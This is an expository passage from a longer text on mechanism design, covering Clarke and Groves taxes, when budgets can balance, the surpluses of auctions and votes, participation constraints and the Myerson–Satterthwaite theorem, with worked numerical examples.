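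The tax equals the harm to the others, but they don't receive it as compensation. If agents 2 and 3 shared agent 1's 35, each could increase the payment by exaggerating its dislike of the bridge. For example, if agent 2 reported a value of 11 instead of 15, the total would still be positive, the bridge would still go ahead, and agent 1 would owe 39.

### Clarke's original charges

Clarke arrived at these taxes by a different route, for a public good that can come in any quantity. Society first assigns each person a price per unit, and the assigned prices add up to the cost of a unit. People then report their demand, and each person's bill has two parts:

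- The fixed charge is the assigned price times the quantity that the group would choose if this person reported nothing. Clarke treats a silent person as valuing every unit at exactly the assigned price.
- The variable charge covers the units between that quantity and the actual one. For each extra unit, the person pays its cost minus what the others report it is worth to them. If the actual quantity is lower, the person gets the corresponding amounts back.

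The bridge is a good with a single unit, a cost of 90 and an assigned price of 30 for each agent. If agent 1 said nothing, the values would count as 30, 15 and 10. These add up to only 55, so there would be no bridge and no fixed charge. With agent 1's actual report, the bridge is built, and agent 1 pays a variable charge of 90 − (15 + 10) = 65, which is the cost share of 30 plus the tax of 35. Agents 2 and 3 would get the bridge even if they were silent, so each pays only the fixed charge of 30. The three pay 125 in all.

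Clarke pointed out that the contributions always at least cover the cost. In the notation used here, the shares pay for the bridge and no tax reduces the amount they raise. Clarke returns money when someone's report lowers the quantity, but the contributions still cover the cost because he returns at most the assigned price for each unit given up. The shares need not be equal, as *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* notes, so long as they are fixed in advance.

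### Ignoring an agent's valuation or removing the agent

Textbooks often describe the Clarke tax as the loss an agent causes by taking part. In the object and bridge examples, this is equivalent to ignoring the agent's valuation, but the two differ when the agent owns something the others need. Suppose a message must travel over one of two links in a network. Owner 1 would incur a cost of 3 if the message used its link, and owner 2 a cost of 5, so the efficient decision is to use link 1.

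If the designer ignores owner 1's valuation but still allows the use of link 1, owner 2's best result is zero, which is what owner 2 actually gets. Owner 1 therefore pays no tax, but it receives nothing for bearing the cost of 3. Owner 2 pays 3, because owner 1 would have avoided that cost if the designer had ignored owner 2's valuation. These are proper Clarke taxes and they never pay money out, but they amount to conscripting the owners.

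To hire the link instead, the designer computes each h_i using only decisions that leave owner i's link alone. Without link 1, owner 2 would carry the message at a cost of 5, so h_1 is −5, and owner 1 receives 5. Owner 2 pays nothing. The mechanism is still in the Groves family, but somebody has to supply the 5. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) cites the purchase of a path through a network as an example of a Groves mechanism that needs outside money. Cavallo similarly states that payments flow only from the agents to the centre provided there are no positive externalities, meaning that an agent's presence doesn't itself benefit the others.

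### Individual and collective dominance

There are many other pay-only Groves mechanisms. The designer could charge everyone a fixed fee on top of the Clarke tax, for instance, or a fee that rises with the others' reports. Guo and colleagues compare such mechanisms without any assumption about which types are likely, using two definitions. For mechanisms with the same decision rule, they come down to comparing taxes:

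- Mechanism A individually dominates mechanism B if no agent ever pays more under A than under B, and at some set of reports at least one agent pays less.
- Mechanism A collectively dominates mechanism B if the total tax is never higher under A than under B, and at some set of reports it is lower.

Individual dominance implies collective dominance, but not the other way round. Suppose A is the Clarke taxes plus a fixed fee of 1 for agent 2, and B is the Clarke taxes plus a fixed fee of 2 for agent 1. The total tax is always 1 lower under A, so A collectively dominates B. But agent 2 pays more under A, so A does not individually dominate B.

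Apt and colleagues call collective dominance "welfare dominance" and consider it the better standard when the agents' final welfare is what matters. The choice of standard can affect which mechanisms seem worth keeping. Guo and colleagues constructed auctions with four and five bidders in which a no-deficit Groves mechanism is not individually dominated, because every alternative would make some bidder pay more at some reports, but one alternative collectively dominates it. A designer who needs every agent's consent would care more about individual dominance.

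### Why Clarke beats every other pay-only Groves mechanism

Any Groves tax can be written as

t_i = the Clarke tax − r_i(the others' reports),

where r_i is the others' best total minus h_i. If r_i is positive, the agent gets money back, and if it is negative, the agent pays a surcharge. Because r_i ignores agent i's own report, an agent can't change it.

Guo and colleagues prove that the Clarke mechanism individually dominates every other pay-only Groves mechanism if each agent can always find a report that brings its own Clarke tax to zero, whatever the others report. The proof is short:

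1. Take any other pay-only Groves mechanism and hold the others' reports fixed.
2. Suppose agent i sends the report that makes its Clarke tax zero. Under the other mechanism its tax is then 0 − r_i. Since that mechanism never pays anyone, this can't be negative, so r_i is zero or below.
3. r_i stays the same whatever agent i reports. It is therefore zero or below at agent i's true report too, and agent i pays at least the Clarke tax.
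4. This is true for every agent and every set of reports. As the two mechanisms differ, some r_i must be below zero somewhere, and there the agent pays more than under Clarke.

In the object example, the zero-tax report is 0. If agent 1 reports 0, agent 2 wins, the others get 7, which is the most they could have had, and agent 1 owes nothing. In the bridge example, the zero-tax report is the agent's own cost share. An agent who reports that the bridge is worth 30 has a valuation of 30 − 30 = 0, so the group does whatever the others prefer. If agent 1 reports 30, there is no bridge, and if agent 2 does, the bridge goes ahead. Neither agent pays a tax in these cases. Reporting one's own share also works when the shares are unequal, so the theorem covers that case as well. Clarke treats a silent person as having made this report, so abstaining always brings the tax to zero.

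In both examples the agent can claim to be indifferent between all the decisions, and that report works whatever the others say. The theorem only requires that a suitable report exists for each set of reports the others might make, and the agent doesn't need to know those reports in advance. The party guests can't claim indifference, since each must name an ideal number, but Archie can report 50, the average of the other two guests' numbers, and leave their choice unchanged.

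The theorem can fail if the possible types are too restricted. Suppose the designer knows that agent 1 values the object at 8 or more and that nobody else values it above 7. Agent 1 always wins and, whatever it is allowed to report, pays a positive Clarke tax unless the others all value the object at zero. The designer could instead give agent 1 the object and charge nobody anything. This is also a pay-only Groves mechanism, and it individually dominates Clarke.

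Guo and colleagues describe their condition as a slight generalization of one in Cavallo's paper. Cavallo's definition is stricter because it requires that an agent be able to make a report after which nobody is pivotal, so that the total tax is zero and not just the agent's own. When agent 1 reports 0 for the object, agent 2 wins and pays 4, so agent 1 meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. The difference matters for rebates because the designer can safely promise only money that is sure to come in.

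Guo and colleagues compare Clarke only with other Groves mechanisms. A truthful mechanism that sometimes makes the wrong decision might leave every agent at least as well off as Clarke does. Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money*, list as an open question whether any truthful mechanism, including those that decide by lottery, does this for yes-or-no decisions with at least three agents.

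### Any improvement must sometimes pay somebody

For an efficient and truthful mechanism to leave the agents better off than Clarke does, some r_i must be positive for some reports of the others. Agent i then receives money whenever its own report makes its Clarke tax zero. Suppose the designer wants to reduce agent 1's tax on the object from 7 to 5 when the others report 7 and 4. The reduction of 2 can't depend on agent 1's own report, so agent 1 must receive 2 even if it has no use for the object and reports 0.

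The project that costs 30 has the same difficulty. To spare the first person the tax of 5 when the others report 3 and 22, the designer must give that person a rebate of 5 whenever the others make those reports. If the first person reports 10 instead, the project goes ahead, the Clarke tax is zero, and the designer pays out 5. So the designer can remove the charge for a project that doesn't happen only by paying somebody in another case. Whether the other agents' taxes can always cover such payments depends on the problem, and for the bridge it depends on whether the cost shares are equal.

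If agent i doesn't care which decision the group makes, the rule chooses the best one for the others, and agent i's tax is h_i minus the others' best total. In a pay-only mechanism, this tax can't be negative. If indifferent agents should also never have to pay, it must be zero, so h_i must equal the others' best total, which is the Clarke term. This argument applies wherever indifference is a possible type, as it is for the object and the bridge. According to Hashimoto and Shiozawa, Hervé Moulin proved in 1986 the related result that Clarke's is the only efficient and truthful mechanism that guarantees agents a certain minimum of welfare. Moulin assumed that agents may have any valuations. Nakamura (2019), in *Strategy-proof characterizations of the pivotal mechanisms on restricted domains*, identifies exactly which restrictions on valuations preserve such results.

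### When to insist on pay-only taxes

The most obvious reason to choose a tax that never pays money out is that the designer has no fund to pay from. A designer without a fund needs only a total tax that is never negative, since some agents' taxes could finance payments to others. But if the designer has promised money to agents 2 and 3 and agent 1 fails to pay, the designer is in debt. Under a pay-only mechanism, the designer would collect less but owe nothing. A pay-only mechanism also gives no one a reason to join just for the money, since a person who is indifferent to the decision can't gain by joining.

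A seller who keeps the money has a different reason to choose Clarke's tax. Paying bidders would reduce the seller's income, but among pay-only Groves mechanisms, Clarke's is best for the bidders and so collects the least. The seller would like to add a surcharge, but then a bidder who has no use for the object would have to pay for nothing and would stay away. Clarke's tax is therefore the most the seller can charge without driving such bidders off, unless the seller knows something about their values, as in the example of bidders who want one of two items.

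Krishna and Perry (1997), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove a more general version of this result. Among all efficient auctions that bidders are willing to enter, the Clarke mechanism gives the seller the highest expected revenue, even if truth only has to be the best report on average. In a 1998 version of the paper, they extend the result from auctions to efficient mechanisms in general, using a suitably generalized Clarke mechanism. A seller may still earn more by giving up efficiency, for example by setting a reserve price and sometimes keeping the object.

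Sellers and bidders may therefore disagree about the restriction. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* studies a designer who produces identical units after seeing the bids, at a cost that rises with each unit, as with public housing that is built only after the flats have buyers. It considers auctions that are truthful, efficient and voluntary, and in which no bidder would rather have another bidder's result. It shows that, among these auctions, the Clarke taxes are best for the designer whatever the bids. Bidders do better in auctions that pay them subsidies out of the profit, but such auctions are possible only when there are at least three different marginal costs.

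Where nobody is entitled to the proceeds, a pay-only rule costs the group money. Cavallo mentions housemates who own a car together and must decide who gets it on a Friday night, and astronomers competing for time on a publicly owned telescope. The housemates have no seller to pay, yet a pay-only rule forbids returning any of the winner's tax to them. Since that tax could fund payments to the other housemates, they only need the total tax never to be negative. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* notes that some Groves mechanisms meet this condition while paying some agents and charging others.

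## Adding up the taxes: surplus, deficit and the test for exact balance

Whether the housemates can share out the winner's tax depends on what all the taxes add up to, and for a Groves mechanism the sum has a simple form. With every Groves term at zero, the total tax is −(n − 1)S. Any other choice of Groves terms adds their sum to this, so

total tax = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) − (n − 1)S.

The Clarke mechanism's Groves terms for the object are 7, 10 and 10, so the total tax is 27 − 2 × 10 = 7. For the bridge they are 0, 20 and 25, so the total tax is 45 − 2 × 5 = 35.

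### What an imbalance costs

Building the bridge gains the group 5, but the taxes take 35, so the three agents end up with a total of −30. They would have had 0 if nobody had proposed a bridge, or if they had decided by majority vote, since agents 2 and 3 are against it. According to Mitra (2001), in *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems*, Groves and John Ledyard used a very simple model in 1977 to show that majority voting may serve a group better than a Groves mechanism does.

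With these valuations, the Clarke mechanism could hardly have collected more. For yes-or-no decisions, Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, put the upper limit at half the sum of the absolute values of all valuations, which here is (40 + 15 + 20) / 2 = 37.5. The winning side never pays more in total than the losing side loses from the decision, and the losing side never accounts for more than half of that sum.

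Whoever receives the 35 is better off, but agents 2 and 3 can't share it without gaining a reason to exaggerate. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, concluded that the money "must be wasted or given to nonvoters".

Someone has to fund a deficit, and a fixed fee doesn't change that. With every h_i at zero, the designer pays out 10 for the bridge. A fee of 10/3 per agent would balance the books at these reports. But if the bridge were worth only 30 to agent 1, it would not be built, and the agents would pay 10 in fees for nothing. If it were worth 100 to agent 1, S would be 35, and the designer would pay out 70 and collect 10. Green and colleagues considered subtracting a large constant and rejected it because it would mean heavy taxes whenever the group turns a project down. The total stays at zero only if the Groves terms change with S as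 the reports change.

An imbalance also gives the agents a common reason to lie. If agents 2 and 3 agree to report 0 for the object, agent 1 still wins and the total tax falls from 7 to 0, which leaves 7 for the three to share. Laffont and Maskin showed that, when decisions change smoothly with the reports, the whole group is unable to gain from a joint false report if and only if the total tax is the same for every set of reports. The designer can then set that total to zero.

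### A test for exact balance

The taxes balance if, at every set of reports,

(n − 1)S = h_1(reports without agent 1) + … + h_n(reports without agent n).

So the designer needs to split (n − 1)S into n functions, each of which leaves out a different agent's report. With two agents, S has to be a function of agent 1's report plus a function of agent 2's. A given change in agent 1's type must then change S by the same amount whatever agent 2's type is. The two agents therefore can't interact, which leaves them little need for a joint decision.

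For larger groups there is a test that doesn't require guessing the functions. Take two possible types for each agent, an old one and a new one, and let any subset of the agents switch from old to new. That gives 2^n combinations. Add up S over the combinations in which an even number of agents have switched, and subtract S for those in which an odd number have. Call the result the alternating difference of S. For two agents it is

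S(old, old) − S(new, old) − S(old, new) + S(new, new).

If the taxes balance, the alternating difference is zero for every choice of types. The combinations come in pairs that differ only in whether agent 1 has switched. A function that does not depend on agent 1's type has the same value at both members of a pair, and the two values have opposite signs, so they cancel. The same is true of a function that does not depend on some other agent's type, and therefore of a sum of such functions. Mitra attributes this argument to Walker.

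The converse also holds. Suppose each agent's new type is fixed, say at a value of zero, and the old types are the agents' reports. One term in the alternating difference is S at the actual reports. In every other term, at least one agent has switched to the fixed type, so the term doesn't depend on that agent's report. If the alternating difference is zero, S at the actual reports equals minus the sum of the other terms. The designer can multiply each of those terms by n − 1 and add it to the Groves term of an agent whose report doesn't affect it. The designer can therefore use the test both to check whether balance is possible and to construct the taxes.

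### One object

Suppose that each agent values an object at 0 or 1. Then S is 0 if nobody wants it and 1 otherwise. For two agents the alternating difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the taxes can't balance. It is easy to see where they go wrong:

- If both agents report 0, h_1(0) + h_2(0) must be 0.
- If only one agent reports 1, balance requires h_1(1) + h_2(0) = 1 in one case and h_1(0) + h_2(1) = 1 in the other.
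- It follows that h_1(1) + h_2(1) = 2. But S is still 1 when both want the object, so the total tax is 1.

Adding more agents does not make exact balance possible. Half of the 2^n combinations have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so if S were 1 in all of them, the alternating difference would be zero. But S is 0 only in the combination where nobody wants the object, and that combination has a plus sign, so the alternating difference is −1 for every n.

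With p identical objects and n agents, where n is greater than p, the same calculation gives an alternating difference that is, apart from its sign, the number of ways to choose p − 1 things out of n − 2, which is never zero. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, therefore starts from the fact that the cash transfers fail to balance at some valuations. The bridge also fails the test. If it may be worth either 10 or 70 to each of the three agents, their valuations after the cost share are −20 or 40. S is 0 when at most one agent has the high value, 60 when two do and 120 when all three do, so the alternating difference is 3 × 60 − 120 = 60.

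An alternating difference also sets a lower limit on the imbalance. For the two agents with values of 0 or 1, a designer who allows no deficit must collect at least 1 in total over the two cases in which the agents report the same value. The Clarke mechanism collects exactly 1, in the case where both want the object. With three agents, the minimum is 2 over the eight cases and the Clarke mechanism collects 4, which leaves some room for rebates.

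The test uses only the values 0 and 1, but its result also applies to bidders who may have any value between 0 and 100, because balance would have to hold at every set of reports, including those in which everyone reports 0 or 1. By Holmström's theorem, every efficient and truthful mechanism for such bidders is a Groves mechanism, so the test covers all of them.

The conclusion would be wrong if 0 and 1 were the only possible values. The designer could then go down a list of names and give the object to the first agent who wants it, with no taxes. An agent who values the object at 0 loses nothing by saying so, and one who values it at 1 can't move up the list. This rule is efficient, truthful and exactly balanced, but it isn't a Groves mechanism. If values in between are possible, the first agent on the list may value the object less than the second does, so the rule is no longer efficient.

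### How far the impossibility reaches

*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits Green and Laffont's 1979 work with the first proof, mainly for public goods, that efficiency, truthfulness and exact balance are incompatible. Mitra also lists a 1975 proof by Leonid Hurwicz. Such a proof needs only one set of reports at which the taxes don't add up to zero, so a designer might hope that such cases are rare.

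Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems with transferable money, covering both public and private goods, any truthful mechanism fails to reach a Pareto optimal outcome "virtually everywhere". An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could be better off without somebody being worse off, so a mechanism that makes the best decision but sends money out of the group falls short.

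Hurwicz and Walker dropped the assumption that utility is linear in money. In *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (1990), they considered economies whose members can't be divided into groups with no potential conflict of interest between them. They showed that in these economies, any continuous mechanism in which truth is always the best report gives a non-optimal result on an open dense set of preferences. This means that an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can make an optimal result non-optimal, while a non-optimal result stays non-optimal if the change is small enough. Their theorem covers economies in which people only trade goods they already own, with no production or public goods.

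"Virtually everywhere" needs a qualification for yes-or-no decisions, because Hurwicz and Walker's theorem applies to continuous mechanisms and the outcome of a yes-or-no decision jumps. If all three agents favour the bridge, nobody is pivotal and the Clarke mechanism collects nothing, even after any small change in their valuations. When the group chooses a quantity instead, almost everyone shifts the result slightly and owes a small Clarke tax.

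### Where the books do balance

The test also shows where to look for exceptions, because the alternating difference is zero if S is a sum of parts that each involve fewer than n agents.

Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, found the best-known case. They studied firms that share an input from a central agency, which knows only the revenue functions that the firms report, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*. Suppose that agent i values a quantity x at θ_i x − x²/2. The efficient quantity is the average of the θ_i, and

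S = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_n)² / (2n).

Expanding the square gives only squares of single types and products of two types. With three or more agents, each term omits at least one agent's type, so the taxes can balance. They can't balance with two agents, because the product θ_1θ_2 involves both types.

The party given by Archie, Betty and Veronica belongs to this family, because the friends' losses are quadratic too. In their case, the total loss is one sixth of the sum of the squared differences between their ideal numbers, taken pair by pair. The designer can therefore set each h_i to minus one third of the squared difference between the other two friends' ideals. With ideals of 20, 40 and 60, the taxes are:

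| | Clarke tax | Balanced Groves tax |
|---|---|---|
| Archie | 100 | 66.7 |
| Betty | 0 | −133.3 |
| Veronica | 100 | 66.7 |
| Total | 200 | 0 |

They choose Betty's ideal number, and she receives all the money. As in any Groves mechanism, she can't gain by naming a different number.

If S is smooth, the alternating difference turns into a derivative as the gap between the old and the new types shrinks. Balance is then possible exactly when differentiating S once with respect to each agent's type gives zero everywhere. Laffont and Maskin used an equivalent condition to check several other families of valuations, among them θ_i log x − x and θ_i x − x³/3, and found that none of them allows balance. They conjectured that the quadratic family is the only nontrivial one that does. (A trivial case is a group in which everyone always prefers the same quantity.)

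For groups of more than three, the conjecture is too strong. If agent i values x at θ_i x − x^(3/2), with positive types, then S is a constant times the cube of the sum of the types. No term in the expanded cube contains more than three different types, so four or more agents can balance their taxes. More generally, when S depends only on the sum of the types, exact balance requires S to be a polynomial of degree less than n. Mitra cites later papers by Guoqiang Tian, one of them with Liu, that generalise the quadratic result.

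Queues are a different kind of exception. Mitra and Arunava Sen showed in 1998 that exact balance is possible when people wait for a single machine, each job takes one unit of time, and each person's waiting cost rises in proportion to the wait. The efficient order serves people with higher waiting costs first, so in every pair the person with the lower cost waits for the other. The total cost of waiting is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of the lower cost. Each term depends on only two people's costs, so three people are again enough for exact balance. If their costs per unit of time are 10, 7 and 4, one balanced Groves mechanism has the person at the front pay 7 to the person at the back, while the middle person neither pays nor receives anything. The payment equals the middle person's cost, which neither of the other two reports.

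Two people in a queue can't balance their taxes, and adding machines may make balance impossible for larger groups too. Mitra proved that balance is impossible if the number of machines is even, or if there are more jobs than machines but at most twice as many. In all other cases, some structure of waiting costs allows balance.

Groves taxes can balance exactly in a queue but not in an auction of one object. With three bidders, the highest value equals the sum of all three values, minus the lower value in each pair, plus the lowest value of all: 10 + 7 + 4 − 7 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 10. Each bidder's Groves term can use only the other two bidders' reports, so the terms can cover every part of this sum except the lowest value of all, which depends on all three reports. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* identifies some auctions of several objects in which the taxes can still balance.

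### An agent who has nothing to report

Exact balance is always possible if one member of the group has no private information. Suppose the fourth agent is a seller whose value for the object is known to be zero. A Groves term may use everything except the agent's own report, and the seller makes no report, so the seller's term may depend on all the reports. The designer can give agents 1, 2 and 3 any Groves taxes and let the seller receive the surplus or pay the deficit. The alternating difference is also zero, since S doesn't change when the seller "switches".

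The recipient must have no influence on the reports. A seller who can submit a false bid of 9 will raise agent 1's tax from 7 to 9. A group of neighbours usually includes no suitable recipient, because everyone near the bridge cares whether it is built. Tideman and Tullock suggested that pairs of communities could exchange their surpluses. Members of each community would then have no reason to change their own reports, as long as they had no stake in the other community's decision and couldn't affect the reports there.

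### The surplus in an auction

Where exact balance is impossible, the designer needs to know how large the imbalance is likely to be. Suppose that n bidders have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, these values divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest value averages n/(n + 1). The Clarke tax equals the second-highest value, which has two gaps above it, so the expected tax is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

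| Bidders | Expected best value | Expected tax | Left for the bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |

The bidders together keep 1/(n + 1), which is one nth of the value they create. If they gave the object to a randomly chosen bidder and charged nothing, they would keep 1/2 on average, however many bidders there were. A group without a seller therefore does worse under the Clarke mechanism than with a free lottery, even with two bidders, and the gap grows with each additional bidder.

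These figures depend on the distribution of values. If one bidder typically values the object far more than everyone else does, the second-highest value is relatively small and the group keeps most of the gain. In an auction, though, competition pushes the tax up toward the value of the object, and there is no reason for the surplus to vanish as the group grows.

### The surplus in a public decision

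Public decisions are different because one person among many rarely changes the result, so Tideman and Tullock argued that the surplus would be "very small". They estimated it for a public good that costs $1 per unit, of which the group buys Q units. Each of the N voters pays an assigned share, about 1/N, of the cost of each unit. A voter whose value for the last unit differs from that share moves the quantity slightly. The voter's Clarke tax is the area of a small triangle whose height is the gap between value and share and whose base is the change in quantity.

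If the others' demand is moderately sensitive to price, that area is about Q times the square of the gap. Tideman and Tullock thought the squared gap would hardly exceed 1/N² on average. Each voter would then pay about Q/N², and the total would be about Q/N, which is one voter's share of the cost. For a vote on the annual US federal budget, they estimated a total of around $2,000, or about a thousandth of a penny per person. They recommended wasting the money, since even a small group would spend more on running the procedure.

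This order of magnitude is right for quantities. Suppose the n friends planning the party have ideal numbers that are independent draws with a standard deviation of σ. Their Clarke taxes then total σ²/2 on average, whatever n is, which is roughly what a single friend loses by not getting exactly the number they wanted. But this total can be as large as the benefit of asking. If a host already knew the average ideal number in the population, asking everyone would improve the decision by only σ²/2 on average, and the taxes would use that up. If the host's guess is off by δ, asking gains a further nδ²/2, which grows with the group while the expected taxes do not.

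Yes-or-no decisions can produce much larger taxes, as in Tideman and Tullock's example with three voters. Option A is worth 30 and 40 to two of the voters, and option B is worth 60 to the third. Choosing A gains the group 10 compared with B, but the two supporters of A pay taxes of 20 and 30. Tideman and Tullock conceded that taxes may be substantial in such small groups, but expected them to become minuscule with many voters.

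Green and colleagues worked out what happens as the number of voters grows. They treated each person's valuation, net of the cost share, as an independent draw from the same distribution with standard deviation σ. If the average valuation in the population is zero, so that the group is evenly split, the expected total tax grows with the square root of N. For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, it approaches

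σ√N / (2√(2π)), or about 0.2 σ√N.

A person is pivotal only if the others' total is close to zero. The chance of this falls in proportion to 1/√N, while the number of people who might be pivotal rises in proportion to N, so the expected total tax grows in proportion to √N. If σ is $100 and a million people vote, the expected total tax is about $20,000, or 2 cents per person. This looks negligible, and Green and colleagues emphasise that the tax per person goes to zero as N grows.

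However, the benefit per person also goes to zero. With an evenly split population, never building is worth 0, and always building is worth 0 on average. Choosing correctly each time is worth 0.4 σ√N on average, which is $40,000 here. The Clarke taxes take half of that, no matter how large the population gets. A majority vote would sometimes choose wrongly, but it needs no taxes, and for normally distributed valuations it is worth σ√N/π on average, about $32,000. If the money leaves the group, the majority vote is therefore better in this case. It does worse when a few people care intensely and the rest are mildly opposed, as with the bridge.

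If the average valuation isn't zero, the total tax rises at first as the group grows, then falls rapidly toward zero, because the others' total moves so far from zero that one person can't reverse its sign. When the average is a tenth of σ, the expected total tax peaks at roughly 1.2σ with around 100 people and is almost zero with 2,000.

According to Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, Green and Laffont proved that, with finitely many possible projects, the expected tax per person and the expected total tax both converge to zero as the number of participants grows. Rob (1982), in *Asymptotic efficiency of the demand revealing mechanism*, extended this to more general probability distributions, and Mitsui extended it to infinitely many projects. The claim about the total holds when one option is better on average. But when the population is evenly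 split between two options, the total grows with √N, and only the tax per person converges to zero.

Green and colleagues thought the evenly split case matters most in practice. A planner who knows whether the average valuation is positive or negative can be almost sure of the right decision in a large population before asking anyone. The mechanism is most useful to a planner who believes that one option is clearly better but doesn't know which, because it then selects the right option and collects almost no tax.

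## When agents may refuse: participation and the need for outside money

The totals so far assume that every agent takes part. Agents 2 and 3 might not want to, because under the Clarke mechanism the bridge leaves them 15 and 20 worse off than having no bridge. The participation constraint requires that no agent end up worse off than by staying out. Since agent i ends up with S − h_i in a Groves mechanism, the constraint limits how large the Groves term h_i can be, and so how much money the designer can collect.

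### When the Clarke mechanism satisfies the constraint

The Clarke tax never exceeds what a pivotal agent gains by changing the decision, so no agent ends up worse off than if the others had decided without that agent. If no decision can hurt anyone, nobody loses by joining. The three agents competing for the object end up with 3, 0 and 0, and would get nothing by staying away.

Building the bridge can leave some agents worse off. Agents 2 and 3 pay no Clarke tax, but each pays a cost share of 30 for a bridge worth less than 30 to them.

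Whether this breaks the constraint depends on what happens to an agent who stays out. If the town can levy the 30 on every resident, agent 2 owes it even if it refuses to report, and the mechanism leaves it no worse off than refusing would. If contributions are voluntary, staying out is worth zero, because any two of the agents together value the bridge at less than 90 and would not build it. The value of staying out can also depend on the agent's type or on the others' decision. Krishna and Perry mention a firm that stays out of an auction for a new technology and is still harmed when a competitor wins it.

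The participation constraint also depends on when agents decide whether to join. The strictest version requires that an agent never regret joining, whatever the others report. A weaker version requires only that an agent who knows its own type expect to gain from joining. The weakest requires the same of agents who commit before they know their own types.

### An owner and a buyer

Suppose an owner values an object at 30 and a buyer values it at 50, so a sale would produce a total gain of 20. Each knows only their own value, and either value could be anything from 0 to 100. The designer wants a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher, and neither party may end up worse off by taking part.

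The price-list argument for truthful mechanisms settles what each must pay:

- The buyer should get the object at any value above 30, so getting it must cost the buyer exactly 30 more than not getting it. A buyer who doesn't get it will refuse to pay anything. The designer can therefore collect at most 30.
- The owner should sell at any value below 50, so selling must bring the owner exactly 50 more than keeping the object. An owner who keeps it will refuse to pay anything. The designer must therefore hand over at least 50.

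The deficit is at least 20, which is the whole gain from trade. The buyer and the owner each gain 20, and half of their combined gain comes from outside money. A pay-only mechanism cannot work, because the owner will not give up the object for nothing. In a Clarke auction that treated the object as common property, the buyer would pay 30 and the owner would lose an object worth 30 without compensation.

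A price halfway between the two reports would need no outside money, but if the owner reported 30, the buyer could report 31 and pay 30.5. If the price is fixed at 40 in advance, neither can gain by misreporting, no outside money is needed, and either can refuse to trade. This works for this pair, but it would prevent a sale between an owner who values the item at 45 and a buyer who values it at 60.

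The same calculation applies to a retailer and a supplier who plan deliveries together, according to Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*. Without an agreement they fall back on the retailer's usual just-in-time orders, so each needs the other for any improvement, and the deficit equals the whole gain from coordinating. The retailer also runs the mechanism and has to cover the deficit, which cancels its own gain and leaves the supplier with the whole gain. Bergemann and colleagues suggest charging the supplier a fixed activity fee. The fee gives the supplier no reason to misreport, but a supplier who expects to gain less than the fee will decline to take part.

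### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Vickrey had already found that truthful and efficient trade needs a subsidy. A designer might hope to avoid it by asking for less: that truth be the best report only on average, and that each trader expect to gain only on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that these concessions are not enough. They assumed that

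- one owner and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible object, and both are neutral toward risk, with quasilinear utility;
- each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent;
- each value has a positive, continuous probability density over an interval, and the two intervals overlap;
- either can walk away after learning their own value, and no outside money is available.

Under these conditions, no mechanism produces a sale in exactly the cases where the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. The theorem covers every way of bargaining, including rounds of offers, because a mediator could ask both traders for their values and then play their bargaining strategies for them. Any result of bargaining is therefore also the result of some mechanism with truthful reports.

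A buyer who values the object slightly more gains the extra only if they get the object, so their expected utility must rise with their value at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. When both intervals are the same, this utility starts at zero for the buyer with the lowest value and adds up to the full expected gain from trade. By the same reasoning, the owner must also receive the full expected gain. Together they must receive twice what trade creates, so a subsidy has to supply half of what they receive.

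For any two intervals, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest sufficient subsidy as

the integral of (1 − F_2(p)) F_1(p) over prices p from a_2 to b_1.

F_1(p) is the probability that the owner's value is below p, and 1 − F_2(p) is the probability that the buyer's is above it. Their product is the probability that both would accept the price p. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value, a_2, to the owner's highest, b_1, so it covers only prices that each of them might refuse. If both values are uniform between 0 and 100, the subsidy and the gain from trade both average 16.7. If the owner's value is uniform between 0 and 60 and the buyer's between 40 and 100, the subsidy averages 13.7 and the gain 40.4. If the owner's value can't be above 40 and the buyer's can't be below 40, both would always accept a price of 40, and the subsidy is zero.

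The impossibility result depends on the positive density. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the owner's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and each is equally likely. Selling at a price of 2 whenever both agree is efficient, voluntary and balanced. This price stops working as soon as values in between can occur. The result also depends on quasilinear utility. Garratt and Pycia (2014) replace this in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* with the assumption that people want the object more as they grow richer, and find that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility does not respond too strongly to their private information.

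Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. When both values are uniform between 0 and 100, the best balanced mechanism allows a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the owner's. The owner with a value of 30 and the buyer with a value of 50 therefore don't trade. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get 84% of the possible gain. A simple game achieves this result in equilibrium. The owner and the buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the example, the owner asks for 45 and the buyer offers 41.7. A profit-maximising broker who controls the trade would allow a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 50 higher than the owner's.

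### A test for any group decision

Krishna and Perry turned this reasoning into a test for any decision with independent types. The test is to find the most money that an efficient mechanism can raise while every agent is still willing to participate.

1. For each agent, find the most reluctant type, the one that has least to gain from joining compared with staying out.
2. Set h_i to the best total value the group could reach if agent i had that type, minus what that type would get by staying out. The most reluctant type then expects to gain exactly nothing, and all other types expect at least to break even.
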